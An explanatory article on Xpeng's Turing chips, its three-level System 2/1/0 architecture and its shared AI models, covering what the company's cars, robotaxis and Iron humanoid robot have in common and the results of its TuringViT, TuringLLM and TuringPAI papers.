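# Xpeng's Turing chips and shared AI in its cars, robotaxis and Iron robot

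## Xpeng and its November 2026 plan

Xpeng is a Chinese electric car maker based in Guangzhou. It also develops robotaxis (self-driving taxis) and a humanoid robot called Iron. Since 2025 it has put its own AI processor, the Turing chip, in its cars, and the same chip runs the robotaxis and the robot. At its AI Day on 25 November 2026, the company presented the Turing architecture, a single software design for cars and robots, and a schedule for the products that are due to use it.

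Xia Heng and He Tao, two former executives of the carmaker GAC, started Xpeng in 2014. He Xiaopeng, who had founded the browser company UCWeb, was one of their first backers. He gave Xpeng its name and is now its chairman and chief executive. Xpeng delivered 429,445 cars in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, and employed almost 20,000 people at the end of that year. In November 2026 it delivered 60,041 cars, its first month above 60,000, and its total deliveries passed 1.4 million, according to XPENG's *自愿公告 2026年11月智能车交付数据* (2026), a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange.

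Car sales brought in 21.63 billion of Xpeng's 24.28 billion yuan in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as 北京商报's *小鹏营收交付双增 盈利仍待规模兑现* (2026) reported from the company's accounts. Xpeng lost 870 million yuan that quarter and spent more than three times as much, 2.85 billion, on research and development. The two newer businesses are at a much earlier stage. The robotaxi unit got permission in October 2026 to run demonstration services across Guangzhou, and Iron is not yet on sale, though investors put more than $900 million into the robot unit in August. Given how much Xpeng spends on research, it matters a good deal whether the same work can serve several products.

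### The basic ideas

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts through a physical machine. Xpeng also calls it "physical AI". A chatbot can take ten seconds to answer, but a car at 60 km/h travels almost 17 metres every second, and a robot that corrects its balance too late falls over. The AI model therefore has to run on board and finish each calculation in a fraction of a second.

An AI chip runs neural networks, which mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the products. The chip has many small circuits that do this at the same time. Makers rate these chips in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. Xpeng's robotaxi design has four Turing chips with a total of 3,000 TOPS, according to TechNode, or 750 per chip. The rating is a maximum, because circuits do no work while they wait for data from memory. A real model may therefore run well below the rated speed,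 and two chips with the same TOPS may run the same model at quite different speeds.

The model is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in camera images and instructions and outputs a path for a car or joint motions for a robot. Older driving software used separate stages to detect objects, predict where they would go, and choose a route using rules written by engineers. A VLA model instead learns most of the process of turning images into movements from examples. Xpeng released its second-generation driving model, VLA 2.0, in March 2026.

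A model that fits the newest chips may be too large for older ones, such as the Orin-X from the American company Nvidia, which many Xpeng cars still carry. For cars with less computing power, Xpeng makes a smaller model, VLA 2.0 Lite, by distillation, in which engineers train a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher" model. If the teacher gives the possible paths through a junction the probabilities *p* and the student gives them *q*, training adjusts the student over many scenes to shrink the gap between the two, which the standard method measures as the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all the paths. A student can learn more from a teacher than from the same amount of raw driving because the teacher's probabilities include information about alternative paths, while a recording of a human driver contains only the path taken. The student usually still performs somewhat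 worse than the teacher because it is smaller.

Xpeng sells all this to car buyers as NGP, a driver assistance system. The car steers, brakes and follows a route, but a driver must watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. Level 4 on the industry's automation scale means that the car needs no human driver within set areas and conditions. The two can look the same to a passenger, but a Level 4 car can't rely on a driver to correct its mistakes. An assistance system that needs the driver to take over once every few hundred kilometres is still useful, but a robotaxi with the same record and nobody in the driver's seat would be dangerous. Good results from customers' cars are therefore weaker evidence about robotaxis than they might seem.

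### From the first chip to the 2026 AI Day

Xpeng began hiring chip designers in 2020 and publicly showed the Turing chip and the first Iron in November 2024. By April 2025, it was already presenting the Turing as the same chip for cars, flying cars and robots, with mass production due in the second quarter of that year (XPENG, 2025). The first production car with the chip, the G7, went on sale that summer.

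At the AI Day of November 2025, He Xiaopeng said that Xpeng would become an embodied AI business. According to TechNode's report from the event, the company promised to release three robotaxi models in 2026, using cameras without lidar (laser distance sensors) or detailed maps, and to start trial services in Guangzhou and other cities. It also promised that a new Iron with three Turing chips would reach mass production by the end of 2026 and work in factories first. The robot's walk looked so natural that some viewers suspected a person was inside, until its trouser leg was cut open to show that it was a machine, according to 新浪科技's *登顶Waymo智驾榜单，12个SOTA* (2026).

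Xpeng started building its first robotaxi, on the platform of its GX car, in May 2026. In June, He Xiaopeng took personal charge of the robot unit. *From cars to humanoids* (Chen, 2026) reported that he had already been spending at least one full day a week there. His memo to staff called for a final 200-day sprint to mass production, according to Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng Issues Internal Memo* (2026). Counted from the date of that report, 10 June, the 200 days end on 27 December. Employees were riding in test robotaxis by July, according to XPENG's *From Smart EVs to autonomous vehicles* (2026). In September, XPENG's *IRON, the World's First Advanced General-Purpose Humanoid Robot* (2026) announced the opening of the company's robot production lines and the first robot to come off them.

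Xpeng's progress against its November 2025 plans is mixed. Its robotaxi exists and has a permit, but the vehicle that Xpeng describes as its first purpose-built model for the market is now due in 2027. Mass production of Iron has moved from the end of 2026 to January 2027, and the robot's first job has changed from factory worker to shop guide.

### What Xpeng announced on 25 November 2026

The centrepiece of the 2026 event was the Turing architecture. It has three levels of software, for planning, choosing movements and fast control, on top of the physical machine. 杨 (2026), in *小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构VLA 3.0*, also calls it VLA 3.0. That name refers to the whole design, which includes VLA 2.0 as its middle level, and not to a new driving model that replaces VLA 2.0. XPENG (2026) called the design the Turing Physical AI Architecture in its releases for readers abroad.

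The word "Turing" needs similar care because Xpeng uses it for the chip, the architecture and the driver assistance package. It is also part of the name TuringPAI, a method for running VLA 2.0 without a Turing chip. Sia (2026) explained in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* that the method lets VLA 2.0 run in real time on Nvidia's Orin-X.

Xpeng gave dates for most of the products. The table draws on two accounts of the event, TechWeb's *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争，小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构* (2026) and Monika's *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots* (2026). The last date for Iron comes from 潇湘晨报's *小鹏集团11月共交付新车60041台，单月交付量破历史纪录* (2026), which gives the company's timetable as of 1 December.

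| Product | Announcement | Promised date |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with Turing chips | A function that adjusts braking to the traffic ahead when the driver lifts off the accelerator | First models in December 2026 |
| Cars with two Orin-X chips | VLA 2.0 Lite | First cars in December 2026, the rest in the first quarter of 2027 |
| Cars in Europe | First deliveries of NGP | First half of 2027 |
| New cars worldwide | Driver assistance by subscription | Second quarter of 2027 |
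| Robotaxi | Demonstration service with nobody in the driver's seat, in some areas | End of 2026 |
| Robotaxi | YOYO-01, the purpose-built model | 2027 |
| Iron | Mass production of the hardware | January 2027 |
| Iron | Trial work as a guide in Xpeng's own shops | First quarter of 2027 |
| Iron | Launch for business customers | Second quarter of 2027 |
| Iron | Worldwide launch | Second half of 2027 |

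Sources disagree on Iron's launch date. 王 (2026), in *2026小鹏科技日启幕*, a report for the financial wire of the state news agency Xinhua, gave it as February 2027. But 徐 (2026), in *李斌、何小鹏羊城隔空“对话*, quoted He Xiaopeng as giving the second quarter, and the timetable of 1 December agrees, so February is probably an error.

Production of Iron starts in January 2027, and the launch for outside customers comes months later. In between, the first robots go to some of Xpeng's own shops. "Mass production" in the first quarter of 2027 therefore means production for Xpeng's own use, so the production date is little evidence of outside demand.

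Xpeng plans to supply the vehicle and driving system for robotaxis and let partners run the fleets. It said it was in talks with several international ride companies but didn't name them. Private buyers who order a car before Xpeng's subscription service begins will keep their driver assistance for life, while those who order later will pay for it over time. He Xiaopeng defended the change as a way to fund long-term development and pointed out that many rivals already charge this way.

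### He Xiaopeng's case for developing everything together

Xpeng's schedule reflects He Xiaopeng's view, reported by TechWeb, that developing one isolated piece of robot hardware or software in-house will be worth less and less. He thinks success may come to require combining in-house development at every layer, the merging of work from different fields, and worldwide manufacturing. This is a strong form of vertical integration, in which a company makes what it could buy from suppliers.

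The reasoning is roughly that AI models are getting better at understanding and planning, and are no longer the only limit. Whether a robot can do a job also depends on precision, delay, safety, reliability and cost, and much of that depends on motors, joints, sensors and the software that controls them. For example, a model that can recognize a slipping cup helps only if the fingers can feel the slip and the hand can tighten in time. If only one layer improves, the weakest of the others soon limits the gain. Chip, model, control and body must therefore develop together, and each round of training, testing and real-world use should lead to changes in all of them.

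The engineering case for making the parts fit one another is strong, but it is a weaker argument for one company making them all, since a robot maker can also work closely with a chip supplier. Xpeng's own business includes counterexamples. It sells Turing chips to Volkswagen for some Volkswagen models in China, so the chip has value apart from Xpeng's cars. It also offers its engineering to other firms through a unit called XPENG AI Engineering.

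The Orin-X cars could be evidence for either side. VLA 2.0 Lite is to run on a chip that Xpeng did not design, which suggests that the model does not need the Turing chip. But the Orin-X version took extra work on both the model and the low-level software, and it is arriving about three months after the version for cars with a single Turing chip. The dates alone don't show how much of that delay comes from using another company's chip and how much from that chip's smaller computing power.

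He Xiaopeng also has a commercial reason to want robots and cars in the same company. He told the audience that successful robot companies may upend carmakers, and that robots will overtake cars as the largest industry in the medium to long term. Li Bin, chairman of the rival carmaker Nio, took a different view at his own event the same day. He said that the car is itself the most valuable form of physical AI, and that carmakers will next compete over how well they use AI inside their own organisations.

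He Xiaopeng's reasons support developing all the parts of *one machine* together, but they do not show that a car and a humanoid robot should have parts in common. The two aims can conflict, because a chip or model fitted closely to a car is less likely to suit a machine with hands and legs. Xpeng's answer is "one infrastructure, two kinds of product". Cars and robots share computing power, data systems and know-how in control and safety, and each then develops the special abilities that its body and tasks require.

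Sharing could mean that the car and the robot run the same trained model, only that they use the same chip, or that two teams rent time on the same computers and use each other's test software. These would save very different amounts of money and effort. What do Xpeng's cars, robotaxis and robot share, and what does the company gain from it?

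## What the cars, robotaxis and robot share by design

Xpeng's cars and robot share a chip design, a way of dividing up the software, and much of the equipment engineers use to build AI models. The models that turn images into movements appear mostly separate, as does the software that controls the cars' wheels or the robot's joints. The robotaxi is much closer to the car and runs VLA 2.0, the driving model customers already have.

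### Three levels of software

Xpeng's own description, carried by TechWeb, divides the Turing architecture into three levels. System 2 interprets a goal, reasons about it and plans the steps. System 1 uses the plan, the surroundings and the machine's current state to choose the next action. System 0 controls the motors, brakes or joints in real time. Goals and actions pass down to the physical machine, and information about its state and the result of each action passes back up. System 2 also holds the longer-term memory, according to 新浪科技.

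The names come from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman popularised "System 1" for fast, automatic thinking and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thinking. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, has used the same numbering for its software, including a System 0.

The levels exist because some jobs need updating much more often than others. A plan for an errand may stay the same for a minute, while a walking robot may need hundreds of small corrections a second to stay upright. If one large model did everything, it would have to run fast enough to make those corrections. With separate levels, a large model can plan more slowly while small, fast programs keep the machine steady.

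Two of Xpeng's research papers give an idea of how fast these models run. The driving model in *TuringPAI* (2026), by the company's foundation model team, produces 12 new paths a second on one Orin-X chip. *XPACE* (2026), by its robotics team, describes a model that sends Iron about 10 commands a second. At 12 paths a second, a car doing 60 km/h travels about 1.4 metres between paths, and the control software has to follow the old path until the next one arrives. In *XPACE*, Iron handles the same problem by carrying out commands already in the queue while the model prepares new ones, then smoothing the transition between them.

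### One request in a car and one in Iron

Suppose, for example, that a driver tells a car to "park near the entrance". System 2 would work out which entrance the driver means and make a plan, such as driving along the front row to look for a free space that isn't reserved, then trying the next row if there is none. System 1 uses the camera images to choose a path for the next few seconds. If someone pushes a trolley out from between two parked cars, it chooses a path that stops short of them. System 0 converts the path into a steering angle, motor power and brake pressure, and keeps adjusting these if, say, the car picks up speed on a slope. If the space turns out to be too narrow for the doors to open, that result goes back to System 2, which picks another space.

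Suppose a customer in a shop asks Iron to "bring the brochure". System 2 must work out from the conversation which brochure the customer wants, recall where the rack is, and plan the walk, the grasp and the handover. System 1 chooses a route between the people and the display cars. At the rack, it chooses how the arm should reach and how the fingers should close. System 0 moves the joints and shifts the robot's weight so that it doesn't tip over as the arm goes out. If the touch sensors detect the paper slipping, the grip can tighten at once without a new plan. If the rack is empty, System 2 must decide what to do next, which might be to offer the customer a different brochure.

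Both requests go through the same three levels, but the work at each level is very different. Driving mostly means controlling steering and speed. Iron has 76 degrees of freedom (independent ways its parts can move) and more than 1,500 touch points. The car must deal with things further away and moving faster, but it never has to hold anything or keep its balance. A System 1 model for one of these machines would need at least a new output stage and training on new examples to control the other.

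Xpeng's account of Iron's software lists more parts than the three-level diagram: task planning, multimodal understanding (of images, sound and context together), navigation and object handling, whole-body control, and a separate safety monitor. CleanTechnica (2026) reported that the robot can take an instruction, plan a route and avoid obstacles along it, which covers the walking half of the brochure example but not the grasp, which is probably harder.

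In the cars, the braking function due in December 2026 is an example of the levels working together. It uses the driving model's assessment of traffic to set the strength of regenerative braking, in which the motor slows the car by acting as a generator. This lets the model affect the car's behaviour while a person drives, whereas previously it mattered only when the car was driving itself.

### VLA 2.0 and VLA 3.0

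In the cars, VLA 2.0 is at the System 1 level, while "VLA 3.0" refers to the whole architecture. The driving software also has its own version numbers, so the latest version of VLA 2.0 is 6.4.0.

It is less clear which model Iron uses as System 1. Xpeng calls VLA 2.0 the starting point of the architecture, but its description of the robot doesn't name VLA 2.0 as the model that moves it. When the company showed the current Iron in November 2025, Pandaily's *Xpeng Unveils Next-Generation Humanoid Robot “IRON,” Mass Production Planned for 2026* described a "physical-world foundation model" that combined three kinds of model, one for vision and language, one for thought, and a VLA model for action. Many companies make VLA models, so this doesn't show that Iron runs the VLA 2.0 found in the cars.

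Xpeng's claims have also become more modest. In April 2025 it was developing a large model in the cloud, the World Base Model, and promised that this would be a general-purpose model for all its machines, China EV Home reported. With its November 2026 slogan, "one infrastructure, two kinds of product", Xpeng promises common equipment and methods, but each product can still have its own model.

### What "shared compute" means

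Xpeng lists computing power among the things its cars and robots share. Each car, robotaxi and robot carries its own chips and runs its own software on them, and Xpeng describes no common pool of chips that the machines can draw on as they work.

The cars, robotaxis and robot share a chip design. Xpeng developed the Turing for driving and later put it in Iron, according to DIGITIMES's *XPeng's Turing chip expands beyond cars* (2026). Xpeng gives Iron three chips with a total of 2,250 TOPS, or 750 TOPS per chip, the same as in the robotaxi. Advanced chips are expensive to design, and using one in more products spreads that cost over more chips. Iron won't reduce the design cost per chip much until Xpeng makes the robot in large numbers.

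"Computing power" also refers to the data centres where engineers train the models. If two teams share computers, fewer computers sit idle, but training two separate models takes just as much calculation either way. The larger saving comes only when the teams also share a trained model.

Even that saving is modest for a small model. In *TuringPAI*, the driving model and the robot model start from the same vision-language model. Training that shared part took about 11,500 processor-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, not counting the earlier models it builds on. A thousand H800s could do this in about half a day. Engineers' time and data collection probably cost far more, so shared tools may be worth more to Xpeng than shared computers.

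Xpeng prefers to run trained models on the robot itself, citing response time, privacy and running costs. It calls this approach "strong device, weak cloud". Iron's three chips run the large AI models and whole-body control. This reduces the need for the cloud, as Monika put it, but doesn't remove it. For example, partners will be able to download new skills for the robot from the cloud.

The response-time argument is the strongest of the three, at least for movement, because a robot that loses its connection halfway across a shop must still be able to stop safely. The cost argument depends on how much the robot is used. A cloud model costs money each time the robot uses it, while on-board chips cost money up front, drain the battery and limit the size of the model. On-board chips may well be cheaper for a robot that talks to customers all day, but may not be for one that is idle most of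 the day.

Iron can remember faces permanently, according to CleanTechnica, which makes privacy important. In November 2025, Xpeng adopted a "Fourth Law" to stop users' private data from leaving the robot, as TechNode (2025) reported. Storing data on the robot makes a large leak from a central database less likely, but it doesn't determine whether a shop visitor has agreed to be remembered or who can read the memory of a robot that Xpeng has sold.

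### How much each layer has in common

Nearly all of this information comes from Xpeng, and the news reports are not all independent of each other. The account that the finance site Eastmoney published on 26 November matches TechWeb's almost word for word.

Xpeng's descriptions of its own designs are good evidence of what it intends and of which chip it puts in a machine, since anyone who opens the machine can check the chip. They are also fairly good evidence of where the sharing stops, because Xpeng has an incentive to make the sharing sound extensive and still describes separate abilities for each product. But they can't establish how much code or training two products have in common. Two teams could follow the same three-level diagram without sharing any software. The descriptions also can't show that sharing makes either product better or cheaper, which would take experiments and financial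 accounts.

The research papers suggest that the most widely shared piece of AI is the visual encoder, which turns camera images into lists of numbers that the rest of the model uses. *TuringViT* (2026) presents Xpeng's encoder as a common foundation for the company's AI systems, including VLA 2.0, the car's cockpit and Iron's foundation model. Sharing it makes sense because a car and a robot both need to pick out objects and judge distances. However, the version in *TuringPAI* has an extra stage at the front that cuts the number of image pieces to a quarter so that the model can run on an Orin-X. Two products with "the same encoder" may therefore have the same design but different values learned in training.

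The driving and robot versions in *TuringPAI* start from the same trained model but have different output stages, one for a driving path and the other for arm movements. The foundation model team tested the robot version on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, not on Iron. The robotics team used Iron and built its model on a different base. *XPACE* lists 5,000 hours of video of people and robots as training material, and no driving video. The work on Iron therefore shares less with the cars than the simulated work does, though neither paper identifies the model that Iron will use in Xpeng's shops.

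The simulators also differ. XPENG (2026) designed X-World for autonomous driving, and it generates video of what a car's cameras would see. For Iron, *AnyWorld* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) turns video of people handling objects into video of robots doing the same.

The table compares the robotaxi and Iron with Xpeng's cars that have Turing chips. "Probably" marks an inference from CleanTechnica's *AI Transforms the World* (2026), which reported that the robotaxi is a GX that runs VLA 2.0.

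| Layer | Robotaxi and car | Iron and car | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Identical, in different numbers | Identical, in different numbers | CleanTechnica; XPENG |
| Visual encoder | Probably identical | Common design, with an unknown amount of adaptation | *TuringViT* |
| Action model | VLA 2.0 in both, with an unknown amount of adaptation | Separate in the tests on Iron | CleanTechnica; *XPACE* |
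| Control | Probably adapted | Separate, with know-how from the cars | TechWeb |
| Data | Robotaxi development draws on data from the cars | Separate recordings, with tools from the cars | TechWeb; *XPACE* |
| Testing | Probably the same simulator, with extra tests | Separate simulators, with some evaluation tools from the cars | XPENG; Chen and colleagues; Monika |
| Manufacturing | Adapted from the GX | Separate assembly line, with methods from the cars | CleanTechnica; TechWeb |

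The robotaxi has much in common with Xpeng's other cars because it is also a car, with the same kind of body, and drives on the same roads. It differs mainly because it has no driver, so it needs backups for parts that could fail and software that can always bring it to a safe stop. Xpeng expects to use data and engineering from customers' cars in the robotaxi, and to bring improvements from the robotaxi back to those cars.

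A car and a humanoid have least in common in how they are controlled, but some know-how carries over even there. Iron has a version of automatic emergency braking, which in a car applies the brakes when a collision is close. The methods for detecting a person in the way and estimating the time to impact can transfer fairly directly, but the method of stopping can't. A car stays upright when its wheels lock, but a robot that freezes mid-stride may fall on the person in its way, so it has to keep stepping as it comes to a halt.

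Iron's voice system is also derived from the one in the car's cockpit, according to an earlier Xpeng factsheet, and the robot's factory tests follow automotive standards. Xpeng expects its work on the robot's touch and interaction to improve its cars too, but its announcement gives no example of a car feature that began in the robot.

The machines' separate models could still have a common origin. 新浪科技 described a plan in which a large model called WorldGPT learns in the cloud from cars, robot arms, drones and other machines, and engineers then distil a small model from it for each type of machine. A car could benefit from what WorldGPT learned from a robot, even though the two run different software. The distilled driving model that Xpeng's customers already have, VLA 2.0 Lite, came from the company's flagship driving model instead.

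## Experiments with models shared by cars and robots

Xpeng's experiments show that a driving model and a robot model can start from the same trained model and both do well in tests, but not that driving data makes a robot better at handling objects, which would be a much larger gain. Most of the evidence comes from three reports by the company's foundation model team. *TuringViT* (June 2026) describes the visual encoder, *TuringLLM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model, and *TuringPAI* (November 2026) describes a small model with one version for driving and another for robot arms.

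### TuringViT, the visual encoder

TuringViT cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A plain grey patch could be road or the side of a lorry, and only the rest of the image can show which. The encoder therefore uses attention, a calculation that updates each token with information from the others.

Standard attention compares every patch with every other patch. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in total, so each layer of the encoder makes about 16.8 million comparisons. Doubling the image's width and height quadruples the number of patches and multiplies the number of comparisons by sixteen. The computation soon becomes too slow for a car with seven cameras.

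Linear attention avoids this by multiplying in a different order. Each of the *N* patches has three lists of *d* numbers: a query (the information the patch needs), a key (a label for what it contains) and a value (the information it can pass on). The lists for all the patches form three tables, *Q*, *K* and *V*. Standard attention first calculates *QKᵀ*, an *N* × *N* table of scores, then rescales each row with a function called softmax and uses the results to mix the values. It needs the whole table of scores because of the softmax. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the computer can calculate *KᵀV* first. That table is only *d* × *d*, however large the image is, and each patch then multiplies its own query by it.

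The first order takes about *N*²*d* multiplications at each step, and the second takes about *Nd*². With 4,096 patches and lists of 64 numbers, a common length, the second order needs one sixty-fourth as many multiplications. TuringViT also divides the result by *N*√*d* so that a large image doesn't produce much larger numbers than a small one.

However, all the patches use one summary of the image, which tends to blur fine detail. To counter this, Xpeng uses a "gate" to adjust how much of the summary each patch receives, and adds one layer of standard attention after every five linear layers. The larger version of TuringViT has 20 linear layers and 4 standard ones. Its computing time therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of patches, but not exactly, because the four standard layers still compare every pair of patches. With a large enough image, those four layers would take up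 most of the computing time.

### How well TuringViT recognises things

Xpeng trained the encoder on about 0.85 billion captioned images, while SigLIP2, a widely used encoder from Google, was trained on 10 billion. Better captions were a large part of the reason Xpeng's encoder needed fewer images. In a smaller experiment with 25 million image-caption pairs, the average score on six recognition tests was 49.4 with the original web captions. It rose to 60.7 when other AI models rewrote the captions, and to 73.5 when the team also stopped forcing every image into one size and shape. Adding altered copies of the images and then removing the worst 5 million pairs raised it to 76.8.

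The comparison with SigLIP2 somewhat overstates TuringViT's data efficiency, because the count of training examples leaves out what TuringViT gained from models that were already trained. Models trained elsewhere generated the new captions, and TuringViT was first trained to reproduce the outputs of an existing encoder, EVA02-CLIP-E, which had its own large training set. Xpeng has shown that a company can build a strong encoder with far fewer new examples by making good use of existing models. That is useful, but less surprising than a tenfold gain without those models would be.

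The table compares the larger TuringViT with SigLIP2-L, using scores from *TuringViT*. In the first six tests, each encoder picks a label for each image without training on that test.

| Test | TuringViT | SigLIP2-L |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (ordinary photographs) | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet-v2 (a newer set of ordinary photographs) | 78.0 | 77.4 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that misled earlier models) | 89.7 | 84.3 |
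| ObjectNet (objects at unusual angles and in unusual places) | 81.1 | 84.4 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other depictions) | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 73.6 | 75.5 |
| Average of the six | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| Matching images with captions, average | 79.4 | 76.7 |

TuringViT leads SigLIP2 by 0.2 points in recognition, but without the ImageNet-A test, SigLIP2 would lead by 83.2 to 82.4. Image size may explain part of the ImageNet-A result, since SigLIP2 received images 384 pixels wide and TuringViT could use larger ones. In the smaller experiment, allowing different image sizes raised the ImageNet-A score by almost 18 points. The two encoders are probably about equal at recognising objects, but TuringViT is clearly better at matching images with text.

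The loss on ObjectNet matters more for Iron than for a car. Cars on a road are nearly always the right way up, but a brochure or a cup in a shop may lie at any angle. Xpeng attributes the loss to too few difficult images in the training set. Video may help, because it shows the same object from different angles. When the team added a short final training stage with video to the smaller TuringViT, its ObjectNet score rose from 75.7 to 79.7.

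A fairer comparison tried three encoders in the same vision-language model, keeping the language model and training data the same. The model with TuringViT scored best on 19 of 26 tests, tied for best on one and was behind on six. It did well at finding the object that a phrase describes and at reading text in images, both of which a car and a shop robot need to do. It was slightly behind SigLIP2 on BLINK, a test of basic visual judgements such as which of two points is closer.

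None of these tests involves driving or handling objects. Xpeng uses the encoder for both its cars and Iron, but *TuringViT* does not compare it with another encoder on driving or robot tasks. The main argument for sharing it is therefore that it saves computing time. Training the larger version took about 53,500 processor-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, more than four times as many as the shared training in *TuringPAI*. Xpeng saves most of that time whenever a product can use the trained encoder with only small changes.

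### TuringLLM, a language model for both

TuringLLM could become a second shared part. Its full name is Turing-20B-A2B, because it has about 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses about 2 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. It is a "mixture of experts", in which nearly every layer contains 256 small networks, or experts. A router chooses about eight of them for each token, though the number varies, and one larger expert processes every token. This design lets the model store a lot of knowledge without making each step slow.

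Like TuringViT, the model uses five linear layers for every standard layer, here to process long texts with less computation. This could be valuable for a robot that talks to customers for an hour, because it builds up a long record of what they have said and what it has done.

On general tests, TuringLLM is roughly level with Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model that uses all 8 billion of its parameters for every token. TuringLLM scored higher on competition mathematics problems (62.2% against 56.1%) but much lower on school-level word problems (74.5% against 90.1%). Its advantage is clearest on long texts. On a test of finding and combining information at 128,000 tokens, it scored 84.9 and Qwen3-8B scored 61.6. But that length is beyond Qwen3-8B's normal range, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.9.

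To suit the Turing chip, the team chose simple operations that the company's own devices can run and limited how much work each expert can receive at once. That limit makes the timing more regular but reduces accuracy somewhat. In one comparison, it lowered the score on a broad knowledge test from 79.0 to 76.3, and on a Chinese one from 75.4 to 70.5.

*TuringLLM* describes the model as suitable for VLA 2.0 and Iron, but it reports only text experiments and lists connecting the model to TuringViT as future work. *TuringPAI*, published three months later, uses Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B for its language part instead, probably because TuringLLM is so large. TuringLLM is a mixture of experts, so it uses few of its parameters at a time, but the computer must still keep all 20 billion in memory, which is a lot for an older car.

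If Xpeng does use TuringLLM in both its cars and its robots, sharing it will save more computing than sharing the other parts. TuringLLM's main training took about 22 days on 512 H800s, or some 270,000 processor-hours, which is about five times as much as TuringViT took and more than twenty times as much as TuringPAI's shared stage.

### How TuringPAI gets from images to actions

The driving and robot versions of TuringPAI use a vision-language model with 0.65 billion parameters. Of these, 156 million are in the visual encoder and nearly all the rest are in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

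The encoder has to represent each image with fewer tokens because the small language model can't process thousands of them quickly enough. A convolutional stage first passes small filters over the image and merges neighbouring details, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels instead of 16 by 16. Attention layers based on TuringViT then relate the tokens to one another.

The second stage uses extra tokens called "latent queries". They start as averages of the current image at several scales, some covering the whole scene and others small areas. In the attention layers, they collect information from all the image's tokens and from those of earlier frames. The encoder then passes only the latent queries to the language model. There are about 30% as many latent queries as tokens in one frame.

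For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the numbers work out as follows.

| Stage | One frame | Four frames |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of 16 by 16 pixels, without any compression | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Tokens after the convolutional stage | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Tokens passed to the language model | about 307 | about 307 |

The last row stays the same because all the latent queries belong to the current frame. Three extra frames add work for the encoder but not for the language model. The weakness is that information from the earlier frames reaches the language model only if the latent queries have picked it up.

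The driving version uses four frames at 12 per second, which cover a quarter of a second. That is enough to estimate a cyclist's speed, but the frames would no longer show a child who walked behind a parked van two seconds earlier. The team plans to add longer memory.

The team also trained the shared model in two stages. In the first, it trained the encoder to produce tokens that the language model could use, while leaving the language model unchanged. In the second, it trained everything together on a wide mixture of images, video and text, with a larger model built on TuringViT as the teacher. Some of this material requires the model to estimate the distance to a point in the image, the position and size of an object in three dimensions, or how the camera moved between two views. The material includes road scenes and scenes of robots handling objects.

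The team then made two copies of the trained model, added the separate output stages and trained each copy on its own data. In this method, called common initialization, the copies start with the same values but can end up with quite different ones.

### Results for driving

Xpeng calls the driving version VLA 2.0 Lite. The team trained it on about 298,000 hours of the company's driving recordings, cut into 35 million clips of about half a minute each. It takes images from seven cameras and predicts the car's path for the next six seconds as 72 points.

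The main experiment compared this model with a version that had no latent queries and passed every token to the language model. The team gave both models the same recorded scenes and measured how far their paths were from the human driver's. Over six seconds, the compressed model's path was off by an average of 15.7 cm to the side and 99.1 cm along the road, compared with 15.9 cm and 98.6 cm for the uncompressed model. The two models' average and final position errors were all within 1.2% of each other, and some of the compressed model's errors were smaller.

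Both versions still failed a stricter test in about 37.5% of frames, because their final point was more than half a metre off to the side or four metres off along the road. These failures aren't necessarily driving errors, since a driver may brake slightly earlier or later than the model without either being wrong, and the difference grows over six seconds. But the test uses recorded drives, which don't change in response to the model's choices, so it doesn't show errors that would build up on a real road.

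Xpeng therefore tested both versions in its simulator, where the detector flagged a collision failure in 0.258% of frames for the uncompressed model and 0.263% for the compressed one. The compressed model thus had 5 more failures per 100,000 frames. *TuringPAI* gives no margin of error, so the difference may be due to chance. Neighbouring frames come from the same incident, so one extra crash could account for several failures.

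Other results varied more. With compression, the cost scores rose by 11.1% for trying to change lanes without a gap and 6.1% for jerky acceleration, but fell by 6.6% for taking a wrong route. The averages for safety, comfort, efficiency, navigation and obeying traffic rules stayed within 1%.

These experiments show that latent queries reduce the driving model's accuracy very little. They provide less evidence about the compression as a whole, because the "uncompressed" model also has the convolutional stage, which had already removed three quarters of the tokens. They also don't test the effect of sharing, because both versions start from the model that the robot version also uses. The results would look much the same even if a model trained purely for driving were better.

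### Results for handling objects

For the robot version, the team used about 500 hours of recordings from several kinds of robot, roughly one hour for every 600 hours of driving. It then trained the model further on demonstrations of the LIBERO tasks, in which a simulated robot arm moves household objects. The model receives two camera images and the arm's current position. To produce the next six movements, its action part starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps.

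The images are only 256 by 256 pixels, so by the earlier calculation each one reaches the language model as about 19 tokens. That appears to be enough for LIBERO, where the objects are few and easy to see, but it may not be enough to find the edge of a brochure in a full rack.

The robot version succeeded in 1,936 of 2,000 trials, or 96.8%. The published result for π0.5, a much larger model from the American company Physical Intelligence, is 96.85%. The gap is one trial in 2,000, and chance alone could move a result like this by about 0.8 points either way, so the two are level. Xpeng took the π0.5 figure from π0.5's developers and didn't repeat the test. Xpeng's model was better at the tests with different objects and with long tasks, and π0.5 was better at those with different layouts and goals.

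Such a small model matching π0.5 is impressive. But LIBERO no longer distinguishes between strong models very well, because they fail so few of its tasks. Those tasks are also much easier than Iron's planned work. The simulated arm is fixed in place and has a simple gripper, while Iron has to walk, keep its balance and use hands with many joints around people who may get in the way.

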